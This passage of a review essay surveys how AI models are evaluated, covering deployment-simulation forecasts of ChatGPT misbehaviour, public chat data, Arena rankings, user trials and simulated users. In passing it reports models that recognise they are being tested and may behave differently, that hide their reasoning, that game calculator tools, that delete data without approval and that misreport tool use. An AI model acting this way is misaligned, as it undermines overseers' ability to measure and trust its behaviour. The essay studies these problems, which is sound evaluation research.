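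Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than the previous model's rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 others. Splitting the categories this way favours the simulation in the first group, because assuming no change is always wrong by at least 1.5-fold there and by less in the second group. Still, a developer has more to lose from missing a threefold rise than from misjudging a stable rate by a third, and using the previous model's rates as the forecast can never predict a rise.

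The third step, the search for new kinds of misbehaviour, has been tested less. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team later found that its audit of simulated replies would have caught it before the release. This was the only case available to test the audit, because the team knew of no other significant new kind of misconduct in the ChatGPT traffic it studied. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

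### Old prompts or an unfaithful copy

A forecast can fail because users send different messages after the release, or because the simulated product works differently from the real one. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues added a simulation that is possible only after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own users' conversations. This gives three rates for each behaviour:

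- A is the forecast, with GPT-5.4 answering prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic.
- B is the rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from its own traffic, in the same simulation.
- C is the actual rate in GPT-5.4's traffic.

A and B differ only in the prefixes. B and C have the same model and the same source of conversations, so apart from sampling noise, any gap between them comes from the simulation. The total error is the product of the two:

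A/C = (A/B) × (B/C)

Suppose A is 10, B is 20 and C is 40. The old prefixes and the simulation each halve the rate, so the forecast is a quarter of the actual rate. If C were 10 instead, the two errors would cancel and the forecast would look perfect.

For the worst misses, including calculator hacking, most of the error came from the simulation. With a perfectly faithful simulation, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The recorded prefixes came from a period that ended about six weeks before the measurements began, and they contained another model's replies, but neither difference caused the largest errors. The team suspects the main cause was that its software for generating replies differed from the live product's, and says it has since fixed this.

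More recent prompts might improve predictions further. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes in users' messages may not fully explain the weekly variation, because OpenAI was also changing the product's standing instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues nevertheless suggest sampling from the latest traffic instead of a long period.

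If a simulation distorts the old and new models in the same way, comparing two simulations removes the distortion:

corrected forecast = old model's actual rate × (new model's simulated rate / old model's simulated rate)

For harassment, GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6 and its actual rate was 56.0, so the simulation was about a third too low. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5. Multiplying that by GPT-5.2's ratio of actual to simulated rate (56.0/37.6) gives a corrected forecast of about 54, which is closer to the actual rate of 63.4. Across the nine categories for which the paper gives all the figures, this correction reduces the median error from about 1.5-fold to 1.2-fold. The correction was calculated after the fact and on very few categories, but the result suggests that part of the error is easy to remove.

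OpenAI has since adopted a similar comparison. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, compares simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. It predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce about as much prohibited content overall as GPT-5.5, but 40% more sexual content. The card also checks the simulation by replaying GPT-5.5 on its own traffic. The median error was 1.2-fold for prohibited content and 1.5-fold for misconduct, and several of the misconduct errors were too large to be due to chance.

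Those figures correspond to B/C, the error of the simulation alone, and don't show whether the forecasts for a new model came true. OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime.

To protect users, software removes identifying details from the conversations before they are replayed, which can distort the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an apparent rise in made-up facts and suggests that this removal was causing false alarms, possibly more for one model than for the other. If the effect did differ between models, comparing their simulations would not cancel the error.

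### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, threatens the validity of a test because the model may behave differently as a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations that it takes to be real and in 0.1% of those that it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of test conversations, the measured rate will be

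0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.11%

If it mistakes 5% of its users' real conversations for tests, its rate after release will be

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 0.1% ≈ 0.96%

The test would understate the problem almost ninefold. It would measure the real rate only if its conversations looked like a test about as often as real ones do.

Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model, the detector, read whole conversations and classified each as real use or a test. Another monitor looked for metagaming, where the model considers in its written reasoning how someone will grade or oversee it.

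| Conversations | Classified as a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated from real prefixes | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Standard tests of misconduct | 100% | 62–76% |
| Standard tests of ability | 99–100% | 0.8–29% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Its false alarms in real conversations came mostly from users testing the model's abilities or wanting help with school assignments.

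The comparison shows that, at least in ordinary chat, replaying a conversation with a new reply doesn't reveal that it is a test. But the standard tests in the comparison were mostly artificial tasks. OpenAI notes that tests drawn from real traffic, including many of its own, don't have this problem, so the advantage probably comes from using real prompts and would extend to other prompt sets made from users' conversations. Also, a model that can identify a test when asked may rarely mention one unprompted. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being in a test of its conduct in only 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones.

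Later models have more often shown signs of recognising simulated long coding tasks as tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The rate was 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

This matters for the card's main finding, that Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct in 54,218 simulated tasks while Sol received 73. To check whether Astra behaved better because it more often suspected a test, OpenAI repeated the comparison on the tasks where neither model had mentioned one. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags, so awareness expressed in the reasoning does not explain the improvement. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and the same card reports that Astra is better than its predecessors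 at controlling its written reasoning.

### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

A model can answer most chat prompts using only the recorded conversation, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases or websites, and these have changed by the time of the test. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would also risk causing the damage that the test is meant to predict.

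Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent runs a command, this tool simulator writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. They tested it on roughly 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, and gave it four aids:

- a record of the original session, so that the same command gets the same result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
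- a database of past tool calls and their responses
- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything

The team measured realism by showing a judge model the real and simulated endings of each session and asking which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the four aids and 49.5% when it had all of them; random guessing would give 50%. The team had spent eight rounds improving the instructions for both the simulator and the judge, so 49.5% is close to a best case. In the later system cards, the simulated session passed as real 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for Astra, though these tests used a newer model as the judge.

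The record of the original session is least useful when the new model acts differently from the old one, which is also when a forecast is most needed. The new model's commands then have no recorded results, so the simulator has to work them out from the code or invent them.

Some evidence still supports the predictions. The simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously harmful actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored its staff's actual use of the model, it saw increases "of similar magnitude". These sessions took place inside one AI company, and OpenAI warns against treating them as a direct measure of how the model behaves for customers.

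### Public prompts in place of private ones

Outside evaluators have no access to ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from users of a free chatbot. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answered 100,000 of these conversations, and the team compared the results with the actual rates in ChatGPT.

The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private data. In 63.9% of cases, WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, where guessing would give 50%. WildChat did surprisingly well given that its conversations date from 2023 and 2024. An evaluator with no other data can use it to learn which kinds of misbehaviour are common and which are rare, but it is a poor guide to which of two similar models is better.

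In a companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that WildChat's errors were 1.86 times as large as those from private data, whereas the paper's averages imply 1.4 times. They write in a footnote that some figures differ from the paper's because the post adds two models, GPT-5 and the older o3. The post also tracks 19 categories instead of 20, and the two lists differ slightly.

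WildChat did far worse on six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agentic work, such as lying about tools or promising to carry on in the background. They report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with the post's average error of 3.6-fold for all misconduct, since these are six of the eight misconduct categories. The 37 should not be taken literally, because it is based on "raw" errors, which may become enormous when a behaviour hardly occurs in one of the samples. It is still clear that WildChat did worse on these categories, since the difference was also significant on a separate measure that allows for small samples.

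About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had two user messages or fewer, and in 3% the user only said hello. Such short conversations give a model few chances to misreport its work on a long task. The rates measured after release came from ChatGPT, where agentic work is much rarer than in Codex, so WildChat remains untested as a predictor of how coding agents behave.

Outsiders also cannot see the model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error for misconduct rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold in the post, and from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold in the paper, where the difference was not statistically significant. Errors grew more for some behaviours, and roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, presumably because it is hard to tell from a confident answer alone that the model had doubts.

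### From misbehaviour to usefulness

These studies support the claim that replies to recorded prompts can predict large changes in how often a model judge will flag certain faults in ChatGPT. Evaluators who use prompt sets to find the most useful model rely on the broader claim that such replies also predict how useful a model will be.

The same judges graded the simulated and the real conversations, so their mistakes affect both sides of the comparison. If a judge misses half of all cases both before and after the release, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high. Williams and colleagues reused judges that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, but the match between forecast and outcome is no further evidence that the judges are right.

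Usefulness should in some ways be easier to predict than misbehaviour. Good and bad answers are both common, so a few thousand replies give a precise average, while measuring a behaviour that occurs five times in 100,000 replies takes hundreds of thousands of them. OpenAI says the method could apply to any property of a released model, and its first two steps are not specific to misbehaviour.

Usefulness is harder to judge than hate, because a written policy can mostly settle whether a reply contains hate, but not which of two good replies is more helpful. The excluded conversations also matter more for judging usefulness, because people who attach a contract or work through a business account are probably among those who care most about how good the answer is.

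Sheahan and Carroll ranked models by misconduct. They had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 flagged any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-risk scenarios, and for these the two rankings had a correlation of 0.973. The agreement is striking for such different prompts. However, both methods show models improving over time, so both place newer models above older ones, which raises their correlation. Petri is also a test, so the agreement doesn't show that either ranking matches how models behave in use.

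OpenAI developed the simulation, wrote the judges' instructions and holds the traffic, so outsiders can't repeat the central comparison. Another developer could repeat it with its own logs, and Williams and colleagues encourage other companies to measure how well public prompts predict their models' behaviour. WildChat consists of conversations with older ChatGPT models, so it may suit OpenAI's models better than other developers' models.

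To test usefulness in a similar way, researchers would rank several models on recorded prompts, fix the ranking in advance, and then let users of the live product choose between the models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The OpenAI studies contain no such comparison. The models would have to be close in quality for the result to mean much, because large differences are easier to predict. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases where rates changed a lot, but in only 8 of 14 where they did not. A buyer choosing between two leading models usually has to judge a small difference.

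## What only live users can show

Deployment Simulation stops after one reply, before the user can thank the new model, correct it or give up. A recorded prompt also leaves out what the user knew but didn't type, and may leave out what the product remembered from earlier chats. Above all, a recording can't show whether the answer helped.

### What a recorded prompt leaves out

Recorded conversations do contain users' reactions to the old model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, used these reactions to build a test called ExpectBench. They searched 4.8 million WildChat conversations for follow-up messages that showed what an earlier answer had lacked, and turned each complaint or request into a criterion. For example, if a hotel manager asks for a reply to a guest and then writes "shorter, and leave out the building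 work", the two criteria are that the reply is short and that it doesn't mention the building work. The new model sees only the first message, and a model judge grades its answer from 1 to 5 on each criterion.

GPT-4o had the best average of six models, at 2.72, and the other five, all small open models, scored between 2.00 and 2.69. None of these models is current, and the way the team built the test also keeps scores low. Users who were happy with the first answer left no criteria, so the test consists of what an earlier model got wrong or left out, and a new model gets no credit for providing anything else the user wanted.

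Li and colleagues also asked the models to guess the criteria from the first message. Users revealed about three each, but even with ten guesses the best model found only around 40% of them. The researchers conclude that models don't understand what users expect, but some of these criteria may be impossible for anyone to guess. For example, nothing in the manager's first message suggests that the building work is a secret. A good assistant might ask what to leave out, but a test that ends after one reply can't give it credit for asking.

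Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing context by cutting GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length on average. The short versions omitted details such as where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert raters found that GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. It had to guess at details that a professional could have asked the client for. But the raters had judged 89% of GDPval's prompts to be about as clear and detailed as they would expect in real work, so the full versions may not make the tasks much easier than real ones.

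ChatGPT and Gemini can use a person's earlier activity when they answer. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 users of each product paste 13 prompts into their own accounts. The researchers also sent the prompts to the same models through the programming interface, with no history. When the prompt asked for five companies to recommend, Tesla appeared in 93% of the answers without history but 35% of those from users' accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%.

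Answers to factual questions varied too. One multiple-choice question about medicine got all four possible answers across users' accounts. But the team had chosen questions whose answers already varied without any history, so this doesn't show how often history changes a factual answer. For a broader estimate, they gave the models 514 questions from the knowledge test MMLU, adding the chat history or profile of one of ten simulated users. The scores varied by about as much as the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard.

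Wang and colleagues infer that personalisation could completely reorder such a ranking. This could happen only if it affected models differently, since a loss of two points for every model would leave the order unchanged. Some of the variation in users' accounts may also come from other ways the chat products differ from the programming interface, such as their standing instructions. The study measured how much the recommendations varied, not whether they suited the people who received them.

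### Votes between anonymous answers

An arena is a website where users judge models' answers to their own prompts. The best known opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 3 million votes and over 400 public models. The voter knows what the prompt was meant to achieve, which a paid rater can only infer.

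Not every model meets every other, so Arena fits a strength π to each one using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins two-thirds of its votes against C. If C has a strength of 1, B must have a strength of 2, because 2/(2 + 1) is two-thirds, and A must have a strength of 3, because 3/(3 + 2) is 60%. The formula then predicts that A would beat C in 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of votes, even if no user has compared the two directly. With real votes, a program finds the strengths that best fit all the results at once.

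Arena publishes the strengths on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold difference equals 400 points. A is therefore 400 × log₁₀(3/2), or about 70 points, above B. Many neighbouring models are much closer, and a model with a 17-point lead wins only 52.4% of votes.

### Objections to Arena's rankings

In April 2025, a team led by Cohere, a company with its own models on Arena, published a long criticism of the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 2 million votes and 243 models. The team began investigating after noticing that Arena showed voters one of Cohere's models less often than competitors' models.

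"The Leaderboard Illusion" objected mainly to private testing. Arena let some companies enter several unnamed versions of a model, see the scores and publish only the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Picking the highest score inflates a rating even when all the versions are equally good. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions will be rated about 20 points too high on average.

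To test this on the real site, the team entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. The gap is within the margin of error, so luck alone moved a model past four competitors. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, but one version may really have been better. The team also simulated the gain from private testing, but the reported gain is about 100 points for 10 versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, so the simulation is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

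The second objection concerned access to data. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all comparisons, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Each comparison gives the developer one more user prompt, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all data. Old prompts are useful because users repeat them. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

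The team tested how much this data helped by training three copies of a small model on different mixtures. The copy trained without arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of prompts from the site. The copy whose training data was 70% arena data won 49.9%. It scored slightly lower on MMLU, 65.9% compared with 66.5%, so it had improved at the arena's kind of prompt without gaining general knowledge.

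The third objection was that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ratings because the prompts keep changing. English prompts, for example, fell from over 80% to nearly 50% in less than two years. In one of the team's simulations, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% on another. With an equal mix, B would win 55% of the time. If Arena stops showing D while the first kind dominates, B's recorded win rate against D stays close to 90%, and the rating formula spreads the error to the other models.

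Arena's operators defended most of these practices. According to The Decoder, they said they try to meet every developer's request for testing, and they disputed that entering several versions automatically gives an advantage. They also said they publish a score only for the version a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this doesn't answer the criticism, because a company can still use the scores to choose which version to release and leave the other versions' scores unpublished.

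In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena explains that it samples models unequally because showing the best ones more often, whoever made them, gives visitors a better experience. It also rejects the training experiment as unrepresentative of the live site. That objection is fair for the size of the gain, since the experiment measured it on Arena-Hard, which has only 500 prompts, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. But rankings on Arena-Hard closely match those from the site's voters, so training on arena data probably helps on the live site too.

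Arena has since published its ranking code and part of its data, and it has logged every change of method since July 2025, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026. But the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets companies test several versions and receive the results privately, so Arena has not adopted the critics' first recommendation, to publish every score.

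Under the same policy, a privately tested model's score is preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. If the final score is based on those new votes, luck in testing no longer helps, because a version that was lucky once is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. But a company with 27 versions can still release the one that best suits Arena's voters.

Those voters are not typical users. Singh and colleagues note that developers are overrepresented among them, and that a sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded many requests to summarise or check a long document.

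### Voters' taste for style

The Llama 4 model that ranked near the top of Arena's leaderboard in April 2025 was an experimental version, different from the one Meta released. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the experimental version gave longer and more engaging answers than the public one. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to optimise for human preference. Arena then added the public version and tightened its rules.

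Paid raters also tend to favour long and polished answers, but an evaluator can train them or ask them to check facts. Arena's voters are anonymous volunteers who can vote after a glance. Surge AI, which sells human ratings, checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. That figure warrants caution because Surge AI has a commercial interest, and because Arena does separate strong models from weak ones, which it could not do if voters chose no better than a coin toss.

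A ranking can correct for style by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry model. For length, the formula becomes

log-odds that A beats B = (a − b) + c × (length of A's answer − length of B's answer)

where a and b are the logarithms of the models' strengths, and c is the effect of length, which a program estimates from all the votes. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and its answers are always longer by the same amount. If that much extra length gives an answer a 55% chance of beating an equally good one, or odds of about 1.22, the corrected odds are 1.5/1.22 = 1.23. A's corrected win rate is then about 55%. Arena's own correction, called style control, works in this way and also covers formatting such as headings and lists.

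The correction can remove too much, since an answer may be long because it covers more. It can also remove too little, since a program can count words and headings more easily than it can measure flattery or false confidence.

Arena has started to supplement votes with records of what happened in users' sessions. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a 2026 score based on how often a model's command-line calls fail while it works as an agent for users. Whether a command fails doesn't depend on what the user thinks of the model's style, but a session without failed commands may still produce the wrong result.

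### Making medical decisions with a chatbot

Researchers can test whether a model helps people by giving them a task and measuring how well they do it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the *Nature Medicine* trial that Reiter cited as a reason to doubt tests without real users. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

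The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of the scenarios, choose a level of care and name the medical conditions behind their choice. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating the patients.

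| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

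In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 94.9% when they had the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations read closely by the researchers, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants supplied more later. About half of the people who received a relevant suggestion did not include it in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

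The models themselves caused some of the failures. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Models' scores on exam questions did not predict how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on licensing exam questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of the people using the model got the matching scenario right.

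The trial's scoring of conditions may exaggerate the gap in the first column of the table. An answer counted as correct if it named any relevant condition, which favors long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. This doesn't affect the scores for level of care, where everyone picked one of five options and the gap was smaller. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether the people using them would benefit.

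Real patients may be harder to help than Bean's participants, who had a written description of their symptoms in front of them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that medical tests start from a case somebody has already put into words, whereas a patient may begin with a vague worry or a wrong theory. Its tests therefore check whether a model asks key questions first and corrects an unsafe plan.

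### Feeling faster and working faster

People can also be wrong about whether a model has helped them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR's 2025 trial, 16 programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to save them time and still believed afterwards that it had, so METR would have reported a benefit if it had only asked for their opinions.

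An earlier trial at Google found the opposite effect on speed. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 of the company's engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI cut the time they took by about 21%, though with a wide confidence interval. The two trials used different tools, and METR's programmers were working on code they already knew, so there was less for an AI to explain.

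METR (2026) repeated its trial from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for ten programmers from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR believes the true savings are larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

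Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a programmer's tasks and 60% on the other half, with all tasks equally long. The average saving is 35%. If the programmer withholds half of the tasks with 60% savings from a trial, the measured average falls to about 27%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found signs of such differences in METR's data. The estimated saving was 6% over all tasks but 12% on those where programmers had predicted AI would help substantially.

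METR is considering giving everyone fixed tasks, as Google did. This would stop people from choosing which tasks to submit, but it would lose the original trial's main strength, which was measuring programmers on their own work. Some programmers also now run several AI agents at once and do other work while they wait, which makes the time spent on a single task hard to define.

### Simulated users

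Recruiting people is slow, so many evaluators have a language model play the user. The simulator receives a goal, such as changing a flight, and holds a full conversation with the model under test. This adds the later turns that a recorded prompt lacks, though it requires some extra model calls.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how closely simulated users resemble people. They had 451 people play the customer in the 165 tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for airlines and shops that normally uses a simulated customer. They compared the results with those of 31 simulators, using the same agent throughout.

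Each simulator received a score from 0 to 100, the average of six measures. Four cover how users write, give information, seek clarification and react to errors. The other two cover how often the agent succeeds and how users rate it. For each behaviour, the score is twice the smaller of the human and simulator figures, divided by their sum. If people complained in 20% of conversations and a simulator did so in 5%, it would score 2 × 5/(20 + 5) = 0.4, or 40 out of 100.

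The best simulator, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 76.0 overall, while separate groups of people, compared with each other in the same way, scored 92.7. The simulators were too cooperative and too alike, gave all their details at the start, and tended to change course quietly when the agent made a mistake instead of complaining. This made the agent's job easier, so it succeeded more often than it did with people. Simulators also rated the agent too generously. More capable models were not reliably better at playing the user, and four models trained specifically to imitate people scored 67.2 at most.

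The results for success rates were more encouraging than the overall score. When Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rates differed by about 8 percentage points on average between different groups of people, and by 9.6 points between people and GPT-4o acting as the customer. GPT-4o was among the worst at writing like a person, so a simulator may be useful for estimating success rates even if its messages don't read like a customer's. But the people in the study were also acting out written instructions, so they may have differed from customers with their own money at stake.

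Simulated patients were a worse match for real participants in the medical trial, doing better and varying far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Across the scenarios, their success at naming conditions was unrelated to real participants' success.

Reading simulated conversations one at a time can miss this lack of variety. A hundred simulated hotel guests might each seem realistic, but if they all give their booking number in the first message, the test never shows how the model handles guests who forget it. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) therefore compares whole collections of conversations, using about 1,000 real ones from 16 areas of use. Simulators failed to reproduce some behaviour typical of particular areas, so a simulator that works for one product may not work for another.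 *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites research in which simulators estimated agents' performance poorly and hid differences between demographic groups.

Simulators may be better at ranking models than at predicting their exact scores. *MirrorBench* (2026) describes an earlier study, SimulatorArena, in which simulators with user profiles ranked assistants much as people did. That study covered only maths tutoring and document writing, where users' goals are fairly predictable.

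Developers also train assistants on conversations with simulators, so an assistant may learn to do well with the simulator rather than with people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) tested such assistants with human participants, and its results favour simulators based on real behaviour over models that only play a role. Testing an assistant with simulators it had not trained with exposed the same weakness as testing it with people, so an evaluator can run this check before recruiting anyone.

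### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Cost | Control | Repeatability | Closeness to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | Low with a model judge, high with experts | High: every model gets the same prompts | Good, unless models train on the prompts | Can use real requests, but not users' reactions |
| Arena | Free votes, but needs a popular site | Low: visitors choose the prompts and whether to vote | Poor: prompts, voters and opponents change | Users' own prompts and opinions, but not the results of using an answer |
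| Controlled study | High: pay and months of work | High if people follow the assignment | Possible but slow | Measures results, often on tasks that researchers supply |
| Simulated users | Low: extra model calls | High | Good with the same simulator | Several turns, but with users who are too cooperative |

Controlled studies vary widely in cost. In their medical trial, Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total. METR's first trial involved 246 tasks of about two hours each at $150 an hour, or about $74,000. Besides paying participants, researchers have to write the tasks, recruit people and analyse the results. By the time they publish, developers have usually released newer models. Bean and colleagues collected their data in autumn 2024 and published their results in February 2026.

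An evaluator could try to combine the low cost of simulation with the realism of a trial. Simulated users would attempt every task, people would attempt a random sample of them, and the difference between their results on that sample would correct the simulated average, just as human labels correct a model judge. The better the simulated results predict the real ones, the fewer people the evaluator needs. In the medical trial, simulated patients' success at naming conditions did not predict real participants' success at all, so the researchers would have needed about as many people as they would without simulation.
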